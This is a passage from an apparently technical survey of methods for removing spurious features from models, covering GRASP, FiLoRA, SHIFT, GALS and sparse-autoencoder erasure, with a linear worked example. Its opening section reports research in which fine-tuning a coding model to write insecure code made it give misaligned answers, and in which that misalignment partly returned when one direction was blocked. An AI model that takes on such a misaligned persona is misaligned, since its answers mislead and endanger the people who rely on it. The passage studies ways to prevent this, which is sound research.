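They tried two ways of finding these directions. One compares the model's activations on answers that a judge labelled aligned with its activations on answers labelled misaligned. The other, GRASP, uses no labels. It fine-tunes the model once, takes the largest component of the change in each layer's weights, then restarts fine-tuning with that component blocked.

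The next table shows results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The intended task is to write insecure code, which the model did 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Insecure code (intended) | Misaligned answers, all counted | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 59.1% | 4.0% |
| Labelled direction blocked, 1 pass through the data | 78.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
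| Labelled direction blocked, 2 passes | 93.6% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 86.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The misalignment partly returned on the second pass while the labelled direction was blocked. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the same persona along new directions.

GRASP can work without labels because it assumes that the spurious feature causes the largest coherent change to the weights, while the task spreads over many smaller ones. Its success is therefore consistent with the earlier result that nothing in the data identifies the spurious feature. The assumption is plausible for a persona that every example shares. If the task itself caused the largest change, GRASP would block the task.

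The team also tested an adaptation of CAFT that uses the directions found by GRASP. After they fine-tuned a small chat model on subtly wrong medical advice, 2.7% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The adapted CAFT reduced this to 1.3% and GRASP to 0.5%. Neither method used a direction chosen by a person, so the comparison doesn't show how well CAFT works with human knowledge of the concept.

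Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, let the user name the unwanted feature in an instruction, such as one to ignore the visual style of a film poster. Their method adds several groups of small weight updates to a frozen model, one for each kind of evidence, and the instruction determines how strongly each group counts:

W′ = W + Σ g_k(instruction) ΔW_k.

Chung and colleagues didn't test FiLoRA under complete correlation. They used film genres, recordings of emotional speech and image captions, and mostly measured how sensitive the predictions were to each group of updates. When the model was instructed to focus on the true features, sensitivity was 0.184 for the true groups and 0.071 for the spurious ones. When it was instructed to ignore the true features, the figures were 0.069 and 0.153.

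Training FiLoRA also requires examples that separate the features. When an instruction emphasises the spurious features, the model trains on a substitute label that another model predicted from those features alone. The substitute labels matched the real ones only 59% to 68% of the time. Under complete correlation, perfectly predicted substitute labels would equal the real labels on every training example, so the classification loss would not train the model to respond differently to instructions that emphasise different features. An optional penalty could still push the groups' strengths in the intended direction.

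### How outside data identifies the feature

Erasure based on the training labels fails because it can't remove the background without removing the class. The linear example shows both this failure and how outside data avoids it. One way to find the background direction is to compare the average input for each background. In the training data, where inputs are (3y, y), the averages are (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The difference between them lies along (3, 1), and removing that direction from any training input leaves (0, 0).

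In outside data where the background is unrelated to the animal, the average inputs for the two backgrounds are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The direction between them is (1, 0), and removing it from a training input leaves only the true feature, (0, y). This requires some way to tell the backgrounds apart in the outside data, but no labels for the task.

SHIFT and GALS both depend on outside data of this kind. Marks and colleagues interpreted their features using The Pile, a large, varied text collection that surely mentions some male nurses. CLIP learned what birds look like from captioned photographs taken in many places. Such collections partly replace counterexamples, even though none of their examples is in the training set. In background swapping, a person supplies the information directly by marking where the bird is.

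### When the feature is hard to find or remove

People can easily recognise that gender is irrelevant to a profession, but the irrelevance of a patient's shoulder position in a radiograph is much less obvious. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods, and notes that sparse autoencoders often fail on data unlike their training data. Experts also have to decide what counts as spurious. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) points out that they may want to keep a "spurious" concept they expect to work well in practice.

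Automatic guidance can also miss the feature. Petryk and colleagues measured how often the most influential point in a test image lay on the bird, and found that it did 59% of the time with GALS and 46% with ordinary training. In images where CLIP couldn't locate the bird, their classifier also had trouble locating it.

The spurious feature must also be separable from the true one. GALS works only when the two occupy different pixels, and Petryk and colleagues give age and race in photographs of faces as an example where they don't. Autoencoders can have a similar problem. In experiments with artificial data, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when two features often occurred together, the direction learned for one contained some of the other. Removing a "gender" feature might then remove some information about professions, or leave some about gender. Information about gender that nobody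 has inspected could also remain in the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't capture, which was 1% to 15% of the variance in the work of Marks and colleagues.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well an autoencoder separates features. The score is

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

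This gives 0.86 for Marks and colleagues' profession accuracies before retraining. *Aligned Training* (2026) used this kind of test and found that the score depends on how the autoencoder is trained, so poor separation isn't always caused by the language model.

A network may rely on another spurious feature after one is removed. Suppose the linear example has a second spurious feature, making its inputs (3y, 2y, y). If we remove the first feature and retrain from zero, the other two weights grow in the ratio 2 to 1. When the second feature flips, the margin is proportional to −4 + 1 = −3, so the model is still wrong every time. In the X-ray datasets, covering the arrows and side markers would still leave other traces of the source.

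The network also has to learn the true feature at some point. If the spurious feature is removed before training, as with background swapping, the network has to learn something else to fit the labels. Removing it after training works only if the network already represents the true feature. Pythia-70M had probably learned about professions from general text, so the classifier could still reach 88.5% after SHIFT switched off 55 features. The networks trained from scratch on paired digits and vehicles had apparently learned nothing useful about vehicles, so removing their digit features would leave little to classify with.
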